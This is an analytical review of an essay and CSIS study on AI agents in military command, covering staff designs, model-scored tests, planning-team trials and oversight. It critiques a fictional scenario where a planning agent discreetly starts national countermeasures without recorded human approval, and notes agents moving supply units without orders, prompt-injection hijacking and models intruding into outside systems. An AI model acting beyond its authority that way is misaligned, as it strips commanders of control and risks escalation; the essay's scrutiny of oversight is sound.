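# "Agentic Warfare Is Here": Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer on AI agents in military command

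## The essay, its scenario and what it means by agentic warfare

*Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* is an essay by Benjamin Jensen, Dan Tadross and Matthew Strohmeyer about artificial intelligence in military command. The online magazine War on the Rocks published it on April 23, 2025. They argue that AI agents will soon take over much of the analysis and planning that officers in military headquarters now do by hand. By agentic warfare they mean military competition in which software agents work alongside commanders, gathering intelligence, drafting plans and recommending action faster than a human staff could. They expect that the first country to adopt it will gain an overwhelming advantage, and they want that country to be the United States.

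Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and holds a chair at the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. He is also an Army reserve officer, according to his CSIS biography. Tadross runs the public-sector business of Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016 to prepare training data for AI and which now also builds AI systems for governments. Before that he was a Marine and helped set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer, led Scale's public-sector strategy and its "agentic warfare development" when the essay came out. He had earlier run the Defense Department's Global Information Dominance Experiments and been a military fellow at CSIS, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *COL Matt "Nomad" Strohmeyer*.

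### Staffs, chatbots and agents

A commander of a large force cannot follow every enemy movement, fuel depot and weather report, so a staff does it. In an American joint headquarters, the staff has numbered sections. J2 handles intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics, J5 plans, and so on up to J8. The sections divide a problem among themselves and prepare several candidate plans, called courses of action. The commander then combines their work and chooses a plan. Critics call this the Napoleonic staff, after Napoleon, whose army codified it in 1803.

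It is slow. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a white paper by Tadross and his colleague Jared Jonker, puts the time needed for a theater-level plan at up to two years. In a crisis, they write, planners often drop rigorous computer modeling first, because it needs specialists and can take days. (These are the figures of a company that sells the remedy.)

A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. An agent works toward a goal by repeatedly reading the situation, taking a step and checking the result. It needs live data, a language model for reasoning, a memory, and tools such as a database, a simulator or a physical device like a camera. Other software passes work between agents and determines when to refer a matter to a person. For example, a chatbot asked about a fuel report would summarize it, while an agent assigned to keep a brigade supplied with fuel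 would check the stocks every hour, estimate when they will run out and draft the resupply order.

Jensen and colleagues date the arrival of usable agents to the end of 2024 and attribute it to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and new training methods. They strongly emphasize groups of agents that criticize each other's ideas from different points of view. They also write that each agent has access to similar knowledge, which weakens the case for such groups. Ten agents running on one model may well share its blind spots, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among ten officers. The later white paper recommends mixing models from different sources, which would help somewhat.

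### The scenario

The essay opens with a fictional scene in a forward US operations center at 02:35:01 UTC on March 22, 2026, eleven months after publication. A logistics agent searching decades of supply-chain records finds an anomaly. The prices of iron, copper and coal have begun to resemble those in the months before Japan's surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904.

The logistics agent raises an alert, which sets an intelligence agent and a planning agent to work in parallel. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive. The planning agent goes ahead anyway, brings reserve agents online and runs accelerated scenario tests on live data. At 02:38:05Z, three minutes and four seconds after the scene began, new correlations strengthen, and the system looks for more logistics data to reinforce its prediction.

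Moments later the planning agent sends a priority alert to the human war planners, urging them to update their crisis plans and protect key supply lines. At the same time it signals AI systems at the strategic level to begin national countermeasures, which the authors describe as digital smokescreens to protect secrecy. They don't mention a human approving this second message.

The scenario is scene-setting rather than evidence, but it is an odd way to promote AI agents. No attack comes, and the reader never learns whether the warning was right. The one agent assigned to weigh intelligence raises doubts, and the only answer is more correlations, which turn up after the planning agent starts looking. Commodity prices move for many reasons, and a program that compares today's prices with more than a century of records will find resemblances. A commander would want to know how often such an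 alert is false, but "Agentic Warfare Is Here" gives no figure. The system in the scenario also looks for data to strengthen its prediction, whereas a good analyst would look for data that could disprove it.

The essay's vocabulary obscures some of this. It describes the intelligence agent as "cautious," the planning agent as one that "senses urgency," and the whole process as "machine intuition." In working software, those words would stand for scores and thresholds that somebody had chosen, and those choices would determine in advance how much evidence is enough to start the planning.

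### What agents would recommend and what they would do

After the scene, the authors make predictions about three levels of war. The operational level, where the regional combatant commands work, gets the most attention. Agents acting as planners, logisticians and intelligence officers would test the war plans against live data all night, and in the morning the officers would find a list of recommended changes and new risks. The authors expect work that now takes days or weeks to take seconds.

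At the tactical level, agents would track the ammunition and fuel that units use and recommend resupply before anyone asks for it over the radio. They would also speed up damage assessment, which means finding out whether a strike destroyed its target so that the commander can decide whether to hit it again. Agents would order the assessment, judge the result and recommend the next move.

The essay is vaguest about the strategic level. The authors foresee a "defense agentic base" replacing the old defense industry. Its agents would have live knowledge of every commodity, port and wind pattern. They would spot gaps in the country's capabilities and, reasoning better than the best human scientists, devise new technologies to fill them. Those technologies would still have to be manufactured, and the essay doesn't explain how, although the authors expect the new base to make the industrial complexes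 of the past irrelevant.

"Agentic Warfare Is Here" mostly has agents recommend and people decide when force is at stake, but it mostly lets agents act on their own when they are handling information or other software. This distinction lies in the choice of verbs, so a reader who skims could miss it and think that Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer want machines to run wars.

| | Agents recommend, people decide | Agents act |
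|---|---|---|
| Opening scene | New crisis plans, protection for supply lines | Call up reserve agents, run scenarios, signal other AI systems to start countermeasures |
| Tactical | Resupply, repeat strikes, reinforcements, use of the code they write | Watch sensors, order damage assessments, report losses to agents at higher headquarters |
| Operational | Changes to war plans, responses in a crisis | Steer sensors, wargame options, discard the weaker ones |
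| Strategic | Large resupply orders | Scan for cyber weaknesses, both American and foreign |

The right-hand column gives agents more power than it seems to. An agent that discards options overnight has shaped the commander's decision before the commander wakes up, and a foreign government that detects a scan of its networks may not care that no human ordered it. The countermeasures in the opening scene fit the pattern least well, because they are national action and a machine starts them.

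"Agentic Warfare Is Here" was too hopeful about timing. It predicted that if the United States moved first, agents would be working in parallel with warfighters "in the coming months" and war plans would change as new data came in. Nine months later, Scale AI described plans that update themselves from live sensor data as "not yet a capability."

### The three recommendations

The authors' recommendations are much more modest than their predictions. They want the armed forces to use agents in exercises now, because practical lessons will come only from trying the systems in realistic conditions. They also want investment in computing power and data, and think the military should organize its data with the care it gives a weapon. Finally, they want a new kind of staff, in which agents join the planning teams and roles, routines and doctrine change to accommodate them. Three months later, Jensen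 and Strohmeyer published a CSIS study comparing three designs for such a staff.

Tadross had given a good example of the data problem to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He told the senators that a command exercise produces large amounts of chat between staff members, and that the hard drives are wiped or put into storage afterwards (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). Those records show how a staff works through a problem, and developers could use them to train and test agents. This is probably the most practical idea in the case, and it doesn't depend on the grander predictions coming true.

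Jensen later shifted his emphasis to officer education. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), an article for general readers in The Conversation, he called it the most important reform and wanted officers to learn to build agents as well as use them.

### The authors' interests and Scale AI's product

Jensen and colleagues disclose their main conflict of interest near the start. They write that two of them are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Defense Department, and so have a commercial as well as a patriotic interest in American preeminence. They describe the third author as someone who "is just sick of losing wars."

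That is candid about Tadross and Strohmeyer but incomplete about Jensen. His Futures Lab had been Scale's partner since November 2023, according to Semafor's *Scale AI partners with think tank CSIS to use artificial intelligence* (2023). Scale gave the lab access to Donovan, its platform for using language models on government data. Neither side's announcement mentions money, and Scale is absent from CSIS's *Corporations*, an undated list of the think tank's corporate donors. Still, the two organizations' work overlapped with the essay's subject. Eight days after the essay appeared, Wang said at CSIS that some of Thunderforge, Scale's military planning project for the Pentagon, came out of work with the think tank, and his host credited Jensen by name, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). All of this was public, but someone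 who read only the essay would think Jensen was the one author with no link to Scale.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also connects the parties. It paid for the staff study, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, and in September 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with Scale, worth $100 million according to Collins (2025).

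Scale AI was using the phrase "agentic warfare" before the essay came out. Tadross used it at the March hearing. When the chairman, Senator Mike Rounds, asked what it meant, Tadross said that agents do much of the low-level staff work and humans supervise the process, which is a plainer definition than any in the essay. Scale AI now has a product by that name. Its sales page contrasts "current warfare," where people with decades of knowledge in one field take days to decide, with "agentic warfare," where models with about 4,000 years of knowledge need minutes. The essay had credited a single agent with a millennium of knowledge, and neither text explains how its figure was calculated.

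The white paper of January 2026 repeats the essay's argument at greater length and adds two systems. Agentic Alerting monitors sensor feeds and points more sensors at anything unusual. Agentic Planning lets officers request simulations in ordinary language. The paper recommends permanent funding for successful prototypes, a possible executive order specifying pilot projects, and language on agentic warfare in the annual defense bill. Its acknowledgments thank the Futures Lab, and Jensen for hosting a roundtable on competing definitions of agentic AI. The company's own definition had broadened by then. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, the post that launched the paper, Tadross and Jonker (2026) define agentic warfare as "deterrence by decisional advantage." This is a theory about preventing wars, and it is much harder to test than a claim about staff work.

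The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Tadross and Strohmeyer know military software from experience, and officers with no commercial stake can confirm or deny that large staffs are slow. The interest matters most where readers have to take the authors' word, which they often do here because the essay reports no trials, error rates or measured time savings. It also matters for the recommendations, since exercises with agents and spending on data would bring business to companies like Scale whether or not the revolution happens.

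Scale's later admissions deserve some weight because they go against its interest. In the white paper, Scale concedes that measures of AI reliability are immature and that an enemy can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. It also describes a 2020 Pentagon test in which software for spotting intruders on camera matched or beat human guards in daylight and full darkness, but performed so poorly at dawn and dusk that the testers advised maximum staffing at those hours. In *Agentic Warfare*, a June post introducing four policy briefs, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that "AI is unreliable without humans" and urged the Pentagon to find out where AI adds nothing to planning. A month later, Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper for European governments, limited agents' near-term authority to reversible steps, such as redirecting sensors or drafting courses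 of action, and required explicit human authorization for anything escalatory.

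## The plan to replace the Napoleonic staff, and how CSIS tested it

Jensen and Strohmeyer made their case more specific in a July 2025 staff study that followed the essay, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. It proposes three ways to rebuild a headquarters around AI agents and favors one, the Adaptive Staff. They also tried to test the designs by having language models score them against Chinese military campaigns. The designs are worth taking seriously, but the scores are weak evidence for any of them.

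### The complaint against the present staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer criticize headquarters for coping with complexity by dividing it up. Each new domain of war, such as space or cyberspace, brings more information and more specialists, who need more people to coordinate them. The organization becomes large and top-heavy, and pushes decisions up to one commander. They think this damages mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how, because a big staff starts trying to run the operation as well as plan it.

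A large headquarters is also vulnerable to attack. In *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much*, his August 2025 summary of the study for Defense One, Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where sprawling Russian headquarters made easy targets for artillery, missiles and drones. The doctrine of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) raises a similar concern for the Americans, because it aims to paralyze an opponent by attacking the networks through which commanders get information and give orders. A staff that can't disperse and reassemble might not survive the first strikes.

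These two problems call for different remedies. A headquarters can make itself harder to hit by splitting up and moving, with or without AI. Agents might fix slow planning, but on this point Jensen and Strohmeyer rely mostly on earlier critics of the staff system rather than on measurements of staffs at work. They also raise a good objection to their own plan. Officers come to understand a problem by struggling through it together, so a staff that leaves that work to software may finish its plan sooner but understand it less well.

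### Three designs

Each design draws on the work of a theorist who studied how people organize and produce knowledge. The study's running example is a ground unit planning a defense.

The Networked Staff is the closest to the present headquarters. It draws on Bruno Latour, a French scholar who studied how scientists, instruments and documents produce knowledge together. It keeps the sections for intelligence, logistics and so on, but with fewer people, and gives each section its own agent. Officers review their agent's conclusions before the commander sees them, while the agents pass data to each other and check what they receive. To plan the defense, a small intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. The result goes straight to the agent for fires (artillery, missiles and the like), which picks target areas, checks them against ammunition stocks and drafts tasks for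 the guns.

If an enemy cuts the links between the agents, each section has to plan alone. Human review may also slow the flow of data. Even with the links intact, nobody below the commander settles disputes between sections, so two of them could fire scarce missiles at the same target while a third waits for support it won't get.

The Relational Staff removes most of the people. It draws on the American sociologist Harrison White, who described society as a set of networks, or "netdoms," that people switch between. In the military version, a netdom is a cluster of agents that covers all the staff functions and runs a whole planning cycle in seconds. Several netdoms work in parallel, and a human "switcher," probably the commander, compares their finished plans. The commander could make a netdom's plans more varied by raising the model's randomness setting, or give it favorite books on how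 to fight. In the example, one netdom plans an area defense that uses the terrain to funnel the enemy into artillery fire. Another plans a spoiling attack, which strikes the enemy before it can advance. The commander chooses between them and sends early orders to subordinate units.

The plan depends on the switcher, because a commander without enough experience or judgment will ask the netdoms the wrong questions. Good switchers would also be scarce, and Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China could target them with deception, blackmail and even assassination.

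The Adaptive Staff is built around the planning cycle, in line with the view of Andrew Abbott, an American sociologist of the professions, that organizations are processes that unfold over time rather than fixed structures. Its human staff, larger than the Relational Staff's and smaller than the Networked Staff's, prompts a planning agent that draws on doctrine and military history. The planning agent sends drafts to operations agents, which consult the functional agents and send back corrections. This creates two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents, and the commander steers by choosing from options that keep changing. In the example, the commander orders a defense along a ridgeline and a river. Staff officers use the planning agent to bring in historical cases and defensive tactics, and an operations agent adjusts the courses of action for unit readiness,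 supplies and the enemy's likely routes.

A plan that is never finished is hard to carry out. Agents waiting for updates could lose the time they were meant to save, and false data from an enemy could circulate through the feedback loops. A commander may also struggle to trace where a recommendation came from. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer therefore want explicit thresholds for when the feedback is good enough to act on. The choice of thresholds might matter as much as the choice of design.

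The example makes the designs easier to picture, but it can't help anyone choose between them, because the commander's problem changes with each design. The agents also never make mistakes, such as misreading the terrain or miscounting the shells, so the reader can't see which staff would catch an error.

### How the researchers tested the designs

The research team first loaded more than 200 texts into Donovan, Scale AI's platform. The texts covered the three theorists, the history of military staffs, American joint doctrine and Chinese military doctrine. The team used them for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question.

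The team then put the same step-by-step prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model had to show that it understood the theorist, imagine a staff based on the theory, list that staff's strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform against three campaigns from PLA doctrine. In the joint blockade, China cuts Taiwan off by sea and air. In the joint firepower strike, it bombards high-value targets such as command centers, logistics hubs and air defenses. In the joint landing, troops arrive by sea and air to seize a foothold for a larger invasion force.

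Finally, in winter 2024, officers with more than a decade of service discussed the models' output in three workshops of about ten officers each. Their comments shaped the written assessment of each design, but the numerical scores came from the models.

Each design received 90 scores, or ten from each model for each campaign if the team spread them evenly. The Adaptive Staff averaged 4.39, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59. The researchers compared the scores using analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. The differences were statistically significant overall and in every campaign.

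| Average score | Adaptive | Relational | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint blockade | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Joint firepower strike | 4.4 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| Joint landing | 4.23 | 4.60 | 3.30 |

The Relational Staff won the landing campaign. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that a landing rewards human judgment and close coordination between different kinds of forces. Their summary puts the Adaptive Staff first "across all models and scenarios," and Jensen wrote in Defense One that it "outperformed alternatives in each case." This is true of the models, since each gave the Adaptive Staff its highest average over the three campaigns, but not of the scenarios. The exception is important because Jensen describes the cross-strait invasion as something China's military has spent decades refining, and an American headquarters preparing for it could reasonably pick the Relational Staff based on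 this table.

The blockade result is also less settled than it looks. The Adaptive Staff scored highest, but Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that in the early days of a blockade a person's restraint may prevent a war, as Soviet submarine commanders' restraint did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They call relational designs an "irreplaceable safeguard" in that phase, yet still recommend the Adaptive Staff because it copes better with speed and complexity. If they are right about the safeguard, escalation, arguably the most important concern in a blockade, counted for too little in the models' scores.

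### What the scores can show

The study's introduction mentions "several wargames," but the method it describes consists of prompts and workshops, and nobody ran an actual staff. The models rated written descriptions of hypothetical staffs, which they had helped produce earlier in the same series of prompts. The prompts also used the study's definition of agentic warfare, in which agents speed up decisions and help commanders outpace their adversaries, so the method assumed much of what it should have tested.

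Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge some of this, noting several times that the models' answers were based on the assumption that the technology would work, for example that AI would spot patterns in Chinese ship and aircraft movements. So the scores show how the three ideas rank if the agents perform as hoped. The wording of the descriptions may also have affected the scores. A language model, or a human officer, may well give a higher mark to a staff described in terms of real-time feedback and dynamic adjustment than to one described as depending on a few overworked people.

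The ninety scores are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Analysis of variance assumes that observations are independent, but thirty runs of ChatGPT on the same design are closer to one judge answering thirty times than to thirty judges. There were only three models, and they were trained on much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. The significant result means that these models would probably rank the designs the same way again, but it can't show that a headquarters built on the winning design would plan better.

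By the sensible standard in the study's statistical appendix, scores should differ clearly between designs but little or not at all between models. The models' scores differed significantly for every design except the Relational Staff. The Networked Staff's highest score came from Claude (3.83), and the Adaptive Staff's came from ChatGPT (4.6). The authors fairly regard these differences as small, but agreement between models was not the main difficulty.

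The larger gap is that the models didn't score a present-day staff, so the study has no baseline. One of its key findings is nevertheless "Tempo beats mass," which holds that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations." Neither kind of staff produced options in the study, so it didn't test this claim, which is the one that would justify replacing the Napoleonic staff.

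Elsewhere the authors call the results "still only illustrative" and the work a proof of concept, and they consider all three designs worth trying. In Defense One, Jensen adds that general-purpose models contain more information about pop culture than about war, and that a smart model can't make up for a lazy user. These more modest claims fit the evidence much better than the study's headline finding, "Adaptive wins."

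### Trials with real planning teams

Officers have since published accounts of real planning teams using AI. None of the teams tried the three CSIS designs, but the accounts show what a comparison involving human planners looks like and how much of the benefit might come without a new kind of staff.

An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026), comes closest to providing the missing baseline. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the step where a staff works out what its orders require, in the usual way. Two others did it with AI agents they had built on Palantir software. The large team took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, which works out to about 70 person-hours for the large team and 4 for the pair.

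But the pair's briefing was only 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on graphics. The agents could describe a map but not draw it, and they left out risk assessments because their instructions didn't include them. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product, so the agents lost marks for any difference, even an improvement. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. This was one trial of one planning step, but it compared two staffs on the same task, which the CSIS study did not do.

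A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went further and used AI throughout a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on its staff, wrote about it for West Point's Modern War Institute in April 2026. In one case the plans officer talked through a defense in front of a map for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, a pace the captains say most brigades don't reach in such training.

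It did this with its ordinary staff sections. The officers worked out the courses of action by hand and deliberately kept AI out of that step, whereas all three CSIS designs put agents in the middle of it. The tools made errors that could have killed people: wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), control measures that didn't exist, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught them. A much smaller staff would have fewer specialists to catch such errors, which is probably the best practical argument against shrinking headquarters quickly.

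Exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College give some support to the case for redesigning the staff. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report on four exercises in which a few students had access to a language model. The students used it mostly in mission analysis and less as planning went on, often because asking a colleague was easier. Chapa and Cantu conclude that a planning team has to change its structure to get much out of AI. But the changes they propose are modest, and a team could adopt them all while keeping existing staff sections such as the J2 and J4. They suggest prepared prompts, better training and fixed points at which the team must compare its work with the model's.

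They also found that students turned to the model more readily outside their own specialty. An artillery officer filling a logistics job wanted its help, while specialists tended to find its answers redundant. A smaller staff would probably have more officers covering fields that aren't their own. Those officers would get the most help from agents but be the least able to notice when an agent was wrong.

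These accounts rest on student exercises, surveys and the authors' observations, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that AI can save a lot of time on drafting and sorting within the present structure. The case for abolishing that structure needs evidence that a new one would do better with the same tools. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) go further in *AI Command and Staff*, arguing from Army War College wargames that language models aren't yet good enough to justify a major reorganization.

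### The recommendations and who paid for the study

Jensen and Strohmeyer mainly want the Pentagon to experiment, by spending several years running wargames in which rival staff designs face the same scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. They also want a study of how much computing power agentic warfare would need, and classified systems that keep agents running when an enemy disrupts communications. Officers would learn to direct agents and check their work, and agents would record how they reached their recommendations. Developers would retrain the agents within weeks of each major exercise. Most of these proposals make sense whichever staff design is best, and the case for experiments is stronger because the study's own test was so limited.

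The authors state that there was "no other direct sponsorship" besides the money from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That wording doesn't rule out indirect support, and the web page for CSIS's Futures Lab lists Scale AI among the program's supporters, along with Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and several government agencies. The page doesn't specify whether Scale gave money, software or both.

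The sponsor has a stake in the main recommendation as well. The authors want the same Pentagon office to run the wargames and to build them on the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a program Strohmeyer used to direct. They partly guard against this by asking for evaluators from outside the Defense Department. Those evaluators could start by adding an ordinary staff to the comparison, with the same scenario, deadline and AI tools as the other staffs. Without one, nobody could tell whether a faster plan came from the new structure or just from the software.

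## Whether humans stay in charge when agents do the planning

The essay and the staff study both keep a human commander at the top, but the essay spends only three sentences on how that commander would control the agents. Jensen and colleagues suggest a "human-on-the-loop framework" and automated tools that monitor the agents. With a person on the loop, the system acts while the person supervises and can step in, but it doesn't have to wait for approval before each action, as it would with a person in the loop. They conclude that planning and operating at machine speed doesn't mean humans are inherently "off-the-loop."

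The claim is true but weak. Designers can still make fast software stop and wait for a person. But agents are much easier to supervise when they plan than when they act. If they test a thousand versions of a war plan overnight, officers can read the results in the morning and reject them all. Once agents act on a plan, a supervisor has to notice the action, understand it and stop it before it takes effect, which gets harder as the agents get faster. Monitoring software could help the supervisor notice, but the supervisor would then depend on that software too.

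### Who answers for the countermeasures

The essay's opening scene shows the difficulty of keeping humans in charge. Even an attentive supervisor would learn of the national countermeasures only when they started, and perhaps not even then, because the planning agent sends its signal "discreetly."

Jensen's own Futures Lab later published six good questions for such cases in *Lost in Definition*, a January 2026 CSIS brief on what companies mean by "agentic AI." The researchers compared definitions from firms including Google, IBM and Amazon. All of the definitions required autonomy but differed on what counts as autonomous. The researchers worry that a military buyer could ask for "agentic capabilities" and get a chatbot, or a system with more freedom to act than anyone realized. They therefore want agencies to use the six questions to classify each system by its place in the organization.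 The essay's scene leaves out much of the information needed to answer them.

| Question | In the scene | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system sit in the workflow? | It watches data, judges the threat, drafts responses and starts some of them | Whether any step waits for a person |
| What may it start unaided? | Reserve agents, scenario tests, national countermeasures | Who granted this authority and who can withdraw it |
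| Who works with whom? | Three agents, human planners and AI systems at the strategic level | Who decides when the intelligence agent has doubts |
| Who is responsible when it acts? | No answer | Whether the developer, operator, commander or institution answers for a mistake |
| How do earlier design choices shape its output? | It compares today's prices with old records | Who chose the records and the threshold for an alert |
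| Which human routines does it disrupt? | Officers join after the agents have reached a view | Whether anyone still debates the warning before the response begins |

Responsibility is the most serious gap. Suppose a foreign government mistakes the digital smokescreens for preparations for war and puts its forces on alert. The commander of the operations center never ordered the smokescreens, the officers in charge of the strategic-level systems may not have known about them, and the developers chose the alert threshold long before the crisis. The CSIS researchers expect responsibility in such cases to spread across designers, commanders and institutions. That probably describes how the failure would happen, but responsibility that everyone shares is hard to enforce. Under the military's traditional rule, commanders answer for what their commands do, but this is fair only if the commander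 had a real chance to stop the mistake.

An easy fix in this case would be to delay the countermeasures until a named officer approves them. That might take a few minutes, and the response to a warning based on commodity prices can surely wait that long. The limit would also have to hold in practice. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

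### How many warnings would be real

An officer who has to approve a response also needs to know how much to trust the alarm. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose an enemy is preparing an attack on 1 day in 10,000, or about one day in 27 years. The alarm sounds on 99 percent of those days and stays silent on 99 percent of the others.

Over 10,000 days, the detector will almost certainly catch the one real attack. It will also sound a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 9,999 days, or about 100 times. So only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector is 99 percent accurate.

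Corroborating evidence quickly raises the probability of an attack. The detector is 99 times as likely to sound on an attack day as on an ordinary day, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the first alarm raises them to 1 to 101. If a second, equally accurate source also points to an attack, the odds become roughly even. A third makes an attack about 99 percent likely. But if the second source clearly indicates that no attack is coming, it cancels the first alarm, and the probability returns to 1 in 10,000.

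This arithmetic only works if the sources are independent, meaning that when one is misleading, the others are no more likely than usual to be misleading too. The extra logistics data that the system in the essay looks for might add little, because a strike at a large mine could disturb both sets of figures. Satellite images of troops boarding ships would be much better evidence, because a strike wouldn't produce them.

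A warning with a 1 percent chance of being right still justifies waking an analyst or redirecting a satellite, since those steps take few resources and are easy to reverse. It doesn't justify countermeasures that the other side might mistake for the start of a war. After ninety-nine false alarms, the officers on duty may well ignore a correct warning.

### When officers defer to the software

*Lost in Definition* would allow less thorough testing for tools that only give advice. This may be a mistake, because their advice can still sway the people who make decisions. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

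The Army War College has seen this with Scale AI's Donovan platform. The college first tried it in May 2025, in what its *Issue Papers* describe as the first classified wargame about war plans at the theater-army level. William Barry and Blair Wilcox reported on the trial in *Centaur in Training*. The main problems, according to Wilcox and Pfaff's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (2025), were that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and couldn't recall earlier work unless users managed its memory. The government's funding covered licenses but no further development, so Donovan's performance didn't improve.

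Wilcox and Metcalf describe a Pacific wargame on July 18, 2025. Because of the earlier results, the organizers discouraged one team from using Donovan at first. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the team realized only after thirty minutes of play. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

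The players found the error, so human oversight didn't fail completely. But they took about ten times as long as the essay's agents need to start countermeasures. The team had also started its thinking from Donovan's plan, and this anchoring made the flaw harder to see.

The other exercise, on July 1, is weaker evidence. Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent, but the students made the same omission. The facilitator noticed it by comparing them with earlier classes, and Wilcox and Metcalf regard that kind of learning from past patterns as the machine's limitation. They don't report that anyone asked Donovan which regional interests the proposal had left out. The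 exercise suggests that a staff can't count on a model to supply what the staff has forgotten. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which is an encouraging sign about automation bias.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential," and Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models would probably handle resource limits better. But people may still defer to them too readily, because users stop checking a tool that rarely fails. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

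Kahn and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public in nine countries. Training may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove it, and survey answers may not reflect how the cadets would act in combat.

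### A better result at the staff college

The Army's Command and General Staff College had much more success with a wargame on November 12, 2025. Instructors and students who took part describe it in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. Two groups of 16 officers spent three days planning an Indo-Pacific campaign. An AI agent then worked out the result of each move, including the enemy's response, the losses and the effect on supplies. The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, apparently as a combined total, while groups working by hand completed one or two each. In the sixth turn, the agent found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers in charge of supplies had missed.

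The officers also corrected the agent repeatedly. For example, they made the enemy more lethal when the agent underestimated enemy missile salvos, and they stopped the agent from moving supply units without orders. The participants say that officers exercised judgment more often than in wargames run by hand, where tired planners run out of time.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference from the War College. The instructors gave the agent a map grid and tables of missile hit probabilities, which helped with the kinds of geography and calculation problems Donovan had. Students spent two hours learning how to prompt the agent and overrule it. The order of work may have mattered even more. These officers had thought through their own plans before the agent assessed them, whereas the War College team began its work with Donovan by asking for a plan.

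The account comes from people who helped build or use the system and want the college to use AI in all its planning exercises, so there is reason to read it with some caution. They describe errors that the officers caught, but they don't know how many got through. The agent produced 800 to 1,200 words a turn, and the meetings to check them lasted 60 to 90 seconds. One person would need three to five minutes to read that much, so the officers must have divided the text, read it beforehand or skimmed it.

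### What models recommend in a crisis

Even a person who approves every action depends on the options the software offers. The Futures Lab and Scale AI have therefore tested which choices language models tend to favor. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has renounced a border treaty and must either accept the old line or send troops into the disputed area. Putting different countries into the roles produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers gave to seven models.

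Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 favored force most, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when it had two options, but mostly switched to threats when given a middle option. Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option questions, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. In the conference version, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek V3 was also among the more escalatory models. All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*.

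The questions have no correct answers, so the scores measure the models' leanings rather than their mistakes. The models also date from 2024, and these results are a poor basis for choosing military software in late 2026.

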